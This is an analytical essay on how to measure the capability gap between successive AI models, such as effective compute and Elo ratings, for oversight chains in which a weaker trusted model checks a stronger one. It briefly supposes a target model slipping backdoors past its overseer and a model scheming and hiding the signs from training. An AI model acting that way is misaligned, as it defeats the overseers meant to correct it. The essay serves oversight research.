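# Units for measuring the capability step between successive AI models

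## What a step between models is and why its size needs a unit

AI developers release models in series, and each new model can usually do more than the one before it. The capability step is the difference in capability between one model and the next, stronger one. Its size matters to a family of AI safety plans in which people check a model they can still judge, then use it to check a somewhat stronger one, instead of trying to check a very powerful system themselves. In each check, the overseer is the weaker, trusted party (a human or a model), and the target is the stronger model being checked. A target that passes becomes the overseer of a still stronger model, and this repeated procedure is called bootstrapping.

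Suppose a company has a model A, which its staff have tested for a year and trust. The company now trains model B, which writes better code than A does. A checks B's code for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that do nothing until a particular input triggers them. As a trial, the staff also tell B to plant some backdoors, and they count how many A finds. If A does well, the company starts to trust B and has it check the code of model C, which is too intricate for A or the staff, so only B judges C. But if B was too far ahead of A and slipped something past it, C's overseer is a model that nobody should have trusted, and the later checks are worth little. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, therefore treat the chance that a whole chain succeeds as the product of the chances that each step succeeds.

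The natural precaution is to keep each step small enough for the overseer to handle. People have been proposing chains of such steps for some years, mostly without saying how small the steps need to be.

### Early versions of the chain

One early version is Iterated Amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The overseer consists of the human and the copies, so it is stronger than the single model that learns from it, but at each point it is only "modestly smarter". Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn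 from.

In their experiments, the task made the size of a step clear. One exercise was to apply a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items repeatedly and say where an item ends up. Applying it 2k times means applying it k times and then k times again, so each level of difficulty doubled the number of repetitions, from two or three up to between 32 and 63. General-purpose language models have no such built-in series of levels.

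*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the human-plus-model team inspects the model for safety whenever the training target changes. Here, the step is how much the model changes between two inspections.

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued in *Alignment MVP* for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thinks a weaker party can check a stronger one because evaluation is often easier than generation. For example, he finds it much easier to tell whether a research idea is promising than to come up with one. OpenAI built its Superalignment team around a similar plan, which was to make a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed this plan in the AXRP interview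 *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). His 2022 post gives no figure for how much more capable the next system may be.

Clymer's argument in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* depends far more on the size of the step. He imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for 3 months. It builds a simulation of the same researcher working for 6 months, which builds one for 12 months, then 24, and eventually many decades. Each simulation faces only a small distribution shift, meaning a small difference between the situations in which it was tested and those in which it will act. If the shift is small, Clymer argues, honest behaviour should carry over unless the successor is deliberately faking it, so the overseer can concentrate on detecting fakery. He writes that "the smallness is important". He responds to the worry that errors compound by arguing that each generation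 notices and repairs what went wrong, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the centre after a slight nudge.

A harder nudge would send the ball over the rim, and the picture does not show where the rim is. One commenter pointed out that many computations do not get much faster when split among parallel workers, short of an exponential number of them, so many 3-month researchers will not in general match one researcher with 6 months. Clymer granted that this way of building a successor was probably very suboptimal and said he had chosen it for illustration. Another commenter objected that the first model in the chain may already scheme against its makers, and that training against the signs of scheming may mostly teach it to hide them. Clymer regards that as the main problem for humans to solve. Small steps therefore help only if the chain starts from a trustworthy model.

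One sceptic summed the idea up as people of IQ 60 controlling people of IQ 80, who control people of IQ 100, and so on to 140. This changes the unit from Clymer's doubling of working time to a gain of 20 IQ points. Neither of them says how many IQ points correspond to a doubling of working time, so we can't tell whether their steps are the same size.

### Small by what measure

"Small enough" compares the step a developer is about to take with the largest step at which the overseer still does its job. The comparison is meaningless unless both are measured in the same unit. A developer could truthfully call the same model a small advance, because it scores a few points higher on some test, and a large one, because its training took ten times the computation.

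Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order carries information, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences represent equal amounts, and one may only move the zero and change the size of the unit (x′ = ax + b, with a positive). A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and the only permissible change is multiplication by a positive constant. Length, weight and periods of time have ratio scales. Stevens placed intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", so one shouldn't assume that the 20 points from IQ 60 to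 80 equal the 20 from 120 to 140.

Suppose three models have time horizons of 1, 4 and 10 hours. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

| Model | Time horizon | Step from the previous model, in hours | Same step, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | | |
| B | 4 hours | 3 | 2.0 |
| C | 10 hours | 6 | 1.3 |

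In hours, the step from B to C is twice as large as the step from A to B. In doublings it is only about two thirds as large, since log₂(10/4) is 1.32 and log₂(4/1) is 2. The order of the models is the same in both columns, but the order of the steps reverses. If A oversaw B successfully, and the company has a rule never to take a larger step than one that has already gone well, the rule allows B to oversee C when steps are measured in doublings but not when they are measured in hours.

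*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) calls a scale hyperordinal if its permissible transformations preserve the order of differences as well as the order of values, so that x − y < u − v implies φ(x) − φ(y) < φ(u) − φ(v) for every permissible transformation φ. Taking logarithms of the three horizons violates this condition, because 4 − 1 is less than 10 − 4 but log 4 − log 1 is greater than log 10 − log 4. If taking logarithms is a permissible transformation of a scale, then, that scale can rank models but not the steps between them. Ranking steps requires at least a hyperordinal scale, and calling two steps equal or adding steps along a chain requires an interval scale.

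Measuring time horizons in hours doesn't settle how to measure the step between two models. Time has a ratio scale, so 10 hours is both 6 hours more than 4 hours and 2.5 times as long. A later note at the end of Wright's *S. S. Stevens Revisited* criticizes Stevens for putting additive and multiplicative relations together under the one word "ratio", and the difference matters for time horizons. Hours measure the length of the tasks, and whether capability grows by the hour or by the doubling is a separate question. For bootstrapping, the relevant evidence would be whether a 4-hour overseer catches a 10-hour target more or less often than a 1-hour overseer catches a 4-hour target.

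### Log-odds

One way to get differences with a fixed meaning is to start from contests or tests and ask how often a model succeeds. The raw success rate makes a poor unit because it runs out of room. A model that already succeeds 96% of the time can gain at most four percentage points, however much better it becomes. The usual repair is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in ability, d, into a probability of success, p:

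p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Solving for d gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. If one model beats a second in 75% of contests, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.10. If the second model beats a third equally often, the log-odds add up to 2.20, or odds of 9 to 1, so the first should beat the third 90% of the time. Against a fourth model, one more equal step down, the odds are 27 to 1 and the success rate is 96.4%. Starting from 50%, the three equal steps in log-odds add 25, then 15, then 6.4 percentage points to the first model's success rate.

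Adding log-odds relies on an assumption about the contestants that data can contradict. The assumption comes from what Suppes and Zinnes call the Bradley-Terry-Luce equation, in which each contestant has a strength v and a beats b with probability v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)). The odds are then v(a) / v(b), and the log-odds are ln v(a) − ln v(b). The equation fixes the strengths only up to a common multiplier. Taking logarithms turns that multiplier into an added constant, which cancels in subtraction, so the step between two contestants has a definite size. But strengths that satisfy the equation do not always exist. If the first model in the example beat the third only 80% of the time, no set of strengths would fit all three results, and a single number per model would misdescribe them.

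Three of the five candidate units below (ratings, benchmark indices and time horizons) are based on this curve. It makes steps comparable within one set of opponents or tasks, but a lead of 1.10 in answering exam questions may correspond to a much smaller or larger lead in finding a backdoor.

### What the unit has to do

The chain of overseers places four demands on a unit.

1. Someone can measure it before relying on the new model. A reading that arrives after B has started to oversee C comes too late to stop anything.

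2. Equal steps mean the same thing at different levels. A developer who learns early in the chain how large a step an overseer can handle will want to use that figure again further up. Hours and doublings cannot both meet this demand, and possibly neither does.

3. It still works above the overseer's own level. Christiano and colleagues describe tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, where a single human can neither do the work nor judge how well an agent does it. A unit that depends on the overseer marking the target's answers gives out at the point where the chain most needs it. Tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as a game of Go, avoid the problem, but most useful tasks are not like that.

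4. It predicts whether oversight succeeds. B may know more languages than A without being any better at hiding a backdoor. The part of the difference that does change the chance of success is the oversight-relevant gap, and a general measure of capability may track it badly. Engels and colleagues estimated that, with the same gap of 400 points on a general rating, a chain of checks would succeed anywhere from 9.4% to 51.7% of the time, depending on which of four test games stood in for oversight.

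Trials with planted backdoors test the overseer directly and are probably the best evidence available about the step at hand. But each result covers only one overseer, one target and one kind of task, and a developer needs a unit to apply it to the next overseer and target.

There are five candidate units. Effective training compute (or effective compute) is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which equals the computation older methods would have needed. Its steps are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An Elo rating is a score fitted to wins and losses, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. A benchmark index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into one score per model. The time horizon is the length of task that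 a model can complete, and its steps can be counted in hours or in doublings. Serial speed and copy count are how fast one instance of a model works compared with a human and how many instances run at once. They have to stay two numbers because, as in the objection to Clymer's chain, a hundred copies with a day each are not the same as one worker with a hundred days.

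## Effective training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²² operations.

Effective compute multiplies this physical compute by the gain from better algorithms:

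E = C × A

Here C is the physical compute and A is the efficiency factor, measured against an older reference method. Suppose a company trains its next model with 3 times the compute, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. In OOMs the two contributions add (0.477 + 0.477), so the step is 0.95 OOM. From GPT-1 through GPT-4, each new model used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. That is about 2 OOMs per step before counting any gain in efficiency.

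Effective training compute appears to be a ratio scale in Stevens's terms. If A doesn't depend on the size of the model, choosing a different reference method multiplies every model's E by the same constant, so the ratios between models stay the same. This doesn't show that every 9-fold step adds the same amount of capability, just as a ratio scale didn't show that for hours or doublings of time horizon.

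### Where the efficiency factor comes from

C can be counted directly, but A has to be measured by comparing the old and new training methods. Researchers use each method to train a series of models of different sizes, training every model as well as its compute allows, and plot prediction error against compute. A is the horizontal distance between the two curves. For instance, a Transformer (the standard design for language models) with several later refinements needed about a fifth of the compute of the original design to predict text equally well, so its physical compute is multiplied by about five.

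The other approach measures what the finished model can do and estimates how much compute the older method would have needed to match it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a K-fold increase in effective compute this way, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called its measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

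The two approaches can disagree because an estimate built from inputs includes only improvements that someone has measured separately, while one built from performance rises whenever the model gets better at the chosen tasks for any reason.

They also leave a lot of room for disagreement about how fast A grows. Published estimates run from about 3x a year to somewhere between 16x and 60x, and an intermediate estimate of 6x comes with a range of 1x to 50x. Part of the spread probably comes from measuring different things, such as prediction error in one case and the test scores of finished models in another. To see what it does to a stated step, take two models released a year apart, the second with 4 times the physical compute. (In a piece written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI put the growth of pre-training compute at 4 to 5 times a year.)

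| Yearly gain in efficiency | Step in effective compute | Step in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 12x | 1.1 |
| 6x | 24x | 1.4 |
| 1x to 50x | 4x to 200x | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| 16x to 60x | 64x to 240x | 1.8 to 2.4 |

When a developer compares two steps, the error in the estimate of A cancels only if the steps take equal time. Suppose the first step took six months and 10 times the compute, and the second took eighteen months and 3 times the compute. If A is 3x a year, the first step is slightly larger (1.24 OOMs against 1.19). If A is 16x a year, the second is much larger (2.28 against 1.60). So whether the next step is bigger than one that has already gone well can depend on which estimate of A the developer uses.

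### Gains made after pre-training

Developers add much of a model's usefulness after pre-training, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data), teaching it to use tools or finding better ways to prompt it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. They measured the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without an enhancement, then estimated C′, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C.

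One of their examples is verification, in which a model proposes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second, fine-tuned copy picks the most promising. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a plain fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which took about 26 times as much compute to train. The CEG is therefore above 26, or 1.4 OOMs. Fine-tuning the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer takes about 200 times as much compute with this method.

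When no plain model happens to match the enhanced one, they extrapolate. If a plain model gains b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the enhancement adds g points, then

CEG = 10^(g/b)

On a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute. An agent program that searches through possible actions scored 39 points above an earlier agent. If every 15 points takes ten times the compute, the agent's gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain because it comes from a line through two data points.

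The formula also explains why CEGs can get absurdly large. With a gain of 10 points, the CEG is 10 if scaling adds 10 points per OOM, 100 if it adds 5, and ten billion if it adds 1. A high CEG may only mean that more compute hardly helps on that test. The effect is easy to see in Davidson and colleagues' estimates for Minerva, a language model that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text:

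| Test | CEG of the fine-tuning | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 3.2 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 1.8 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | 5 | 0.7 |

For this one model and one enhancement, the estimated step ranges from 0.7 to 3.2 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues found some of the high estimates implausible and suspect that the straight-line model of scaling fails there. But even their cruder lower bounds differ greatly between tests. Human-feedback training had a CEG above 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, which the training was meant to improve, but it produced no gain on many other language tests.

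A CEG can also vary with model size. Thinking "step by step", for example, helps large models more than small ones. Suppose an enhancement lets a model with 10 units of compute match an unenhanced model with 100, which makes the CEG 10. The CEG can also be defined by the smallest enhanced model that matches the unenhanced model with 10 units. If the enhancement works poorly in small models, that model might need 5 units, which makes the CEG only 2. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid.

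They also suspect that the joint effect of several enhancements on the same task is well below the product of their separate CEGs. If so, the A in E = C × A can't be calculated just by multiplying published gains.

### Compute multiples as triggers for safety tests

AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests. In an early example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to evaluating its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*). Each round involved fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities and then testing it with and without its safeguards, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

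Google DeepMind chose a larger multiple. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), it aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common rule that training text should grow in proportion to model size. Under that rule, compute grows with the square of model size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

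Google also used the multiple in designing its tests. It wanted early-warning tests that a model would pass while it was still at least 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a dangerous capability level, so that the next round of tests would come before the model reached that level. In these policies, this is about as close as anyone comes to reasoning about a step of a stated size.

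Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met that definition if it was ahead by 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric for them. The policy also let the responsible officer limit further training to less than 4x if a model was only just below a danger threshold.

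The 2x, 6x and 4x multiples equal 0.30, 0.78 and 0.60 OOMs. Over a hundredfold increase, the size of the step between early GPT generations, a 2x rule requires six rounds of tests, a 6x rule two and a 4x rule three. These multiples set how often to test. Nobody derived them from the size of step an overseer can handle, so they are not estimates of it.

Google has since moved away from a compute multiple. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version of the same model gets another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google judges whether performance has changed by considering the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general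 benchmarks. Compute still matters through the model's size, but as one factor among several.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a reason why compute had become a less useful measure: advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which allows more frequent releases. For its most serious level of AI self-improvement, the framework uses a model generation as the unit, for example the improvement from the reasoning model o1 to its successor o3. A model reaches that level if it brings about such an improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

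### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet under an earlier version of its policy that already had the 4x trigger. In the company's internal test of agentic coding, models had to understand an open-source codebase and fix a bug or add a feature described in ordinary language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Anthropic acknowledged the improvement but said the new model did not reach the 4x threshold in effective compute at which the company would run its full evaluation protocol.

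The odds of success rose from 0.61 to 1.78, a factor of 2.9, or 1.06 in log-odds. That is nearly as large as the gap between two players when one beats the other 75% of the time. Anthropic estimated the same step at under 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

Some readers concluded that the 4x threshold was too large, since a model could nearly double its score on a realistic test of autonomous work and still avoid a full assessment. One suggestion was that Anthropic should commit to predicting scores on dangerous-capability tests, and revisit both the prediction method and the threshold if a model beat its predicted score by 10% or more.

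Alternatively, the threshold may have been appropriate and the measurement wrong. If Anthropic had measured effective compute only by performance on this coding test, a step below 4x would imply that scaling up Claude 3 Opus fourfold would have added more than 26 points, or over 43 points per OOM. That seems high compared with the 15 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the example above, though that was a different test. Anthropic more likely used another measure, such as prediction error on a broad mix of text. It doesn't seem to have published the calculation, so outsiders can't check.

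There is a further complication in how the two models were probably trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was cheaper to use than Claude 3 Opus, which suggests a smaller model trained for longer. For a given amount of compute, a common rule of thumb is that a model learns most from about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often go far beyond that, because a small model that has read more costs less to run. Suppose a company trains three models in succession:

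| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Physical compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N | 20N | 120N² | baseline |
| Second | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | about the same |
| Third | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | higher |

Each model uses 3 times the physical compute of the one before, so neither step reaches 4x. But the second model is no better than the first, and the third has the full benefit of a 9-fold increase over the first. A performance-based definition causes no problem, because it gives the first two models the same effective compute and makes the step to the third 9x. Under the input-based definition, which multiplies physical compute by an efficiency factor measured on models of the ideal shape, both steps are 3x. Anthropic's rule compared each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If that was the first model, the third has 9x its effective compute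 and needs an assessment. If the company had also assessed the second, for instance because six months of fine-tuning had accumulated, the third is only 3x above it and the compute trigger doesn't fire. A rule with a threshold of "4x effective compute" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which definition applies.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

For reasoning models, developers add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model also learns to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model). Total training compute counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training, and excludes inference compute.

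Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the o1 reasoning model set to think for a long time. Epoch believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On that estimate, the step is at most 1.1x in physical compute, or 0.04 OOM, which is too small to set off a trigger at 2x, 4x or 6x. Epoch thinks the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training.

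Reinforcement learning is not always a better use of compute than inference. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, against each kind of compute over a roughly hundredfold range. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is twice as many OOMs as inference needs. A later chart for o3, in which four OOMs of reinforcement learning took the score from 26% to 88%, fits this reasonably well.

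By rough estimates, a 100-fold increase in training compute is also worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Together, these estimates imply that 2 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute would be worth about 3 of inference or 6 of reinforcement learning. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, since they come from charts without numbers on the compute axis and from a single contest, and newer training methods may well do better.

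The effect of scaling up reinforcement learning on total training compute also depends on how much the model has already had. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training compute, or 0.04 OOM. If it already takes as much as pre-training, as it did for Grok 4, judging by xAI's July 2025 launch, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, or 0.74 OOM. On the slope in OpenAI's charts, both increases add about the same number of points, but a company that limited its steps to half an OOM of total training compute would allow only the first.

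Inference also affects the capability gap between an overseer and its target. The same trained model scored 20% or 80% depending on how long it could think. An overseer with more thinking time than its target may therefore be closer to it than their training compute suggests, and one with less may be further behind. Tools have a similar effect. For example, Epoch AI reports that o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without them.

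### Better models from less compute

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 scores higher on general capability indices. OpenAI hasn't published either compute figure. If GPT-5 did use less, the step between them is negative in physical compute. It is positive in effective compute only if algorithmic efficiency grew by a larger factor than physical compute shrank. If GPT-5 had used half the compute, for example, its methods would have to be more than twice as efficient for it to count as an advance. The main evidence for such a gain in efficiency would be that GPT-5 is more capable, but capability is what effective compute is supposed to measure.

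Some of the missing compute may have gone into other models. In distillation, a smaller student model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The total compute includes training the teacher and running it to produce the outputs, but most compute rules count only the student. They can also leave out the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and in some cases the compute used to generate artificial training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text used compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget.

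Counting the teacher's compute matters more for bootstrapping than for ordinary development. In Iterated Amplification, each model learns from the combined answers of several copies of its predecessor, so every step has a teacher whose compute is easy to leave out. A developer who counts only the student's training run would understate the size of each step.

### After a change of paradigm

Effective compute is measured relative to an older method, which may be unable to match the new method's performance with any amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with agent programs that let a model execute code, store memories and browse the web. A bare language model can't do those tasks at any size, so C′ doesn't exist and the CEG is undefined. They suggest comparing one agent program with another instead, which gives a finite number but starts a new scale with no link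 to the old one.

The same could happen to the whole field. If a new kind of AI gained as much capability from each doubling of compute as current methods gain from a 1,000-fold increase, one doubling would be a step of 3 OOMs in the old units but 0.3 OOM in the new ones. A developer might have found that an overseer can handle a step of 0.5 OOM, and used that limit safely for years. After the change, its engineers would naturally start to measure efficiency against the new method, because that is the one they are improving. The unchanged limit would then allow steps that are ten times too large in the old units.

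Smaller changes have a similar but weaker effect. Reasoning training has already changed the capability gained from an OOM of compute, so a limit calibrated on 2023 models needs recalibrating before it applies to later reasoning models.

### Knowing the step in advance

Despite the many ways this measure can go wrong, the best reason to use it is that a company knows roughly how much physical compute its next model will use before the model exists and can be tested. The company needs that figure to reserve chips and plan the training run. Epoch AI adds that outsiders can audit compute afterwards and compare it across companies.

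Effective training compute has an advantage for a chain of overseers because a developer can choose the size of a step before training, pause the run at every doubling and have the current overseer examine the partly trained model. With a unit based on test scores, the developer can measure a step only after training a model that can take the test.

But the advantage applies mostly to C. Researchers can estimate A from small trial runs, but this helps much more with changes to pre-training than with reinforcement learning, where the gain depends on the base model and the quality of the reward signal. A performance-based measure requires a model to test, although prediction error during pre-training gives an early reading. A developer still can't tell from this whether the extra compute will make the next model better at hiding a backdoor or just better at mathematics, or whether the company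 will use a tenfold gain for a smarter model, a faster one or more copies.

I think Epoch AI is right to propose using compute to pick out which models deserve scrutiny, and other tests to judge how capable they are. The scrutiny has to continue after training ends, because someone may find a better prompt or agent program for a model that has already passed, and its overseer would then face a stronger system than the one it checked. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound, with a safety buffer for enhancements that nobody has found yet.

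## Elo-style ratings

Arpad Elo designed his rating system to predict chess results from earlier ones. A player's rating depends only on whom they beat and who beats them, not on how they trained. An Elo-style rating can therefore measure the step between two AI models without an estimate of their algorithmic efficiency. The models compete, and the newer one's win rate determines the size of the step.

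If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected win rate is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. Solving for D gives 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so a rating difference is just log-odds in another unit, with about 174 points to each unit of natural log-odds.

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
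| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

### Fitting ratings to results

In chess, every game moves both players' ratings, and a surprising result moves them further. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits a player who is still improving. A released model usually stays the same, so fitting its rating to all the results at once makes more sense. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a leaderboard that began with Elo scores and then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. People still call the results Elo ratings.

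The fit looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If every contest has equal weight, these are the ratings at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose three models play 100 contests per pair:

| Contest | Actual wins for the first model | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 62 |
| B against C | 60 | 62 |
| A against C | 75 | 73 |

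The best fit puts A 86 points above B, and B 86 points above C. It matches none of the three results exactly, but A's total is 135 wins in both columns.

Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the differences between them, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to zero and measure the rest from there. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the others in the same fit. Two models that never competed directly can still have comparable ratings, but only if a chain of contests connects them.

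### What the public leaderboard measures

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor chooses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad) and learns the models' names only after voting. By June 2026, Arena had collected 6.8 million votes on 366 models in its text section (Arena, 2026).

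A lead on this leaderboard predicts how often people will prefer one model's answer to the other's. Chiang and colleagues found that the visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But as of January 2024, the average conversation in their data had only 1.3 turns and the average prompt was about 95 tokens, far less than checking a large codebase for backdoors would involve.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome) publishes the ratings every week. Its *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for the week ending 29 November lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 1501 points and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, at 1482, both with reasoning effort set to "high". The step is minus 19 points, so people should prefer the newer model 47% of the time. The drop is unlikely to be a statistical accident, since Arena's own table from two weeks earlier has the same two scores, each with a margin of error of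 4 points.

Opus 4.8 is not necessarily less capable than its predecessor. Its main selling points were agentic coding and multi-step reasoning, which a visitor with a short question may never notice. But if bootstrapping relied on a limit of, say, 100 points per step, Opus 4.8 would pass without further review, however much better it had become at writing code that its predecessor can't check.

The ratings at the top are also close together. In the same mid-November table, the first model has 1526 points and the fortieth has 1475, so voters should prefer the first in only 57% of contests between the two.

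### The pool of opponents, prompts and judges

If the Bradley-Terry model fitted perfectly, ratings wouldn't depend on which opponents a model had met, but in the example above they do. Without C, the gap between A and B would be 70 points, because A wins 60% of their contests. Adding C raises the gap to 86, although neither A nor B has changed and they haven't played each other again. The gap widens because A beats C more often than the other two results would suggest.

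LMArena's operators have to decide how much each pairing should count in the leaderboard's ratings. The *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in 2025 they began to give less weight to battles that appeared more often, so that frequently shown models wouldn't dominate the fit. This change widened the margins of error.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists two Chinese models, Kimi K3 Max and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three boards in the same week of October. Kimi is 5 points ahead overall and 16 ahead on coding prompts, but 18 behind on web development, though the last gap is close to the margin of error. The boards differ more on two successive Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The two were tied at 1502 on the overall board in late November, but two weeks earlier IT之家 had Fable 5.2 ahead by 96 points on the web-development board, an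 expected win rate of 63%. The newer model ran at a different effort setting there, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a developer could reasonably report the step between the two models as either 0 or 96 points, depending on the board.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the ratings would include votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles partway through. Prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The votes also brought two new biases, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the fit to account for each. The judges may be changing too, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards for AI answers have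 risen. A 50-point step in 2026 therefore comes from different prompts, and probably stricter judges, than a 50-point step in 2024.

### Cycles

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of contests, B beats model C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each model wins half of its contests overall, so an Elo fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. More data won't help, because no single number per model can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

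Cycles like this are plausible in oversight. A might catch most of B's backdoors because it was trained on similar code, but miss C's because C writes in a style that wasn't in A's training data. If B and C have equal ratings, a developer relying on the ratings would conclude that A can oversee either of them.

One remedy is to give each model several ratings, such as one per skill. A simpler one is to check how the two models did against each other. Arena publishes the share of contests that each model wins against each other model, so anyone can compare a pair's actual win rate with the rate predicted from their ratings. For a chain of overseers, the actual win rate between an overseer and its target is more useful than the predicted one, and ratings are mostly needed for pairs that haven't been compared yet.

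### Style and substance

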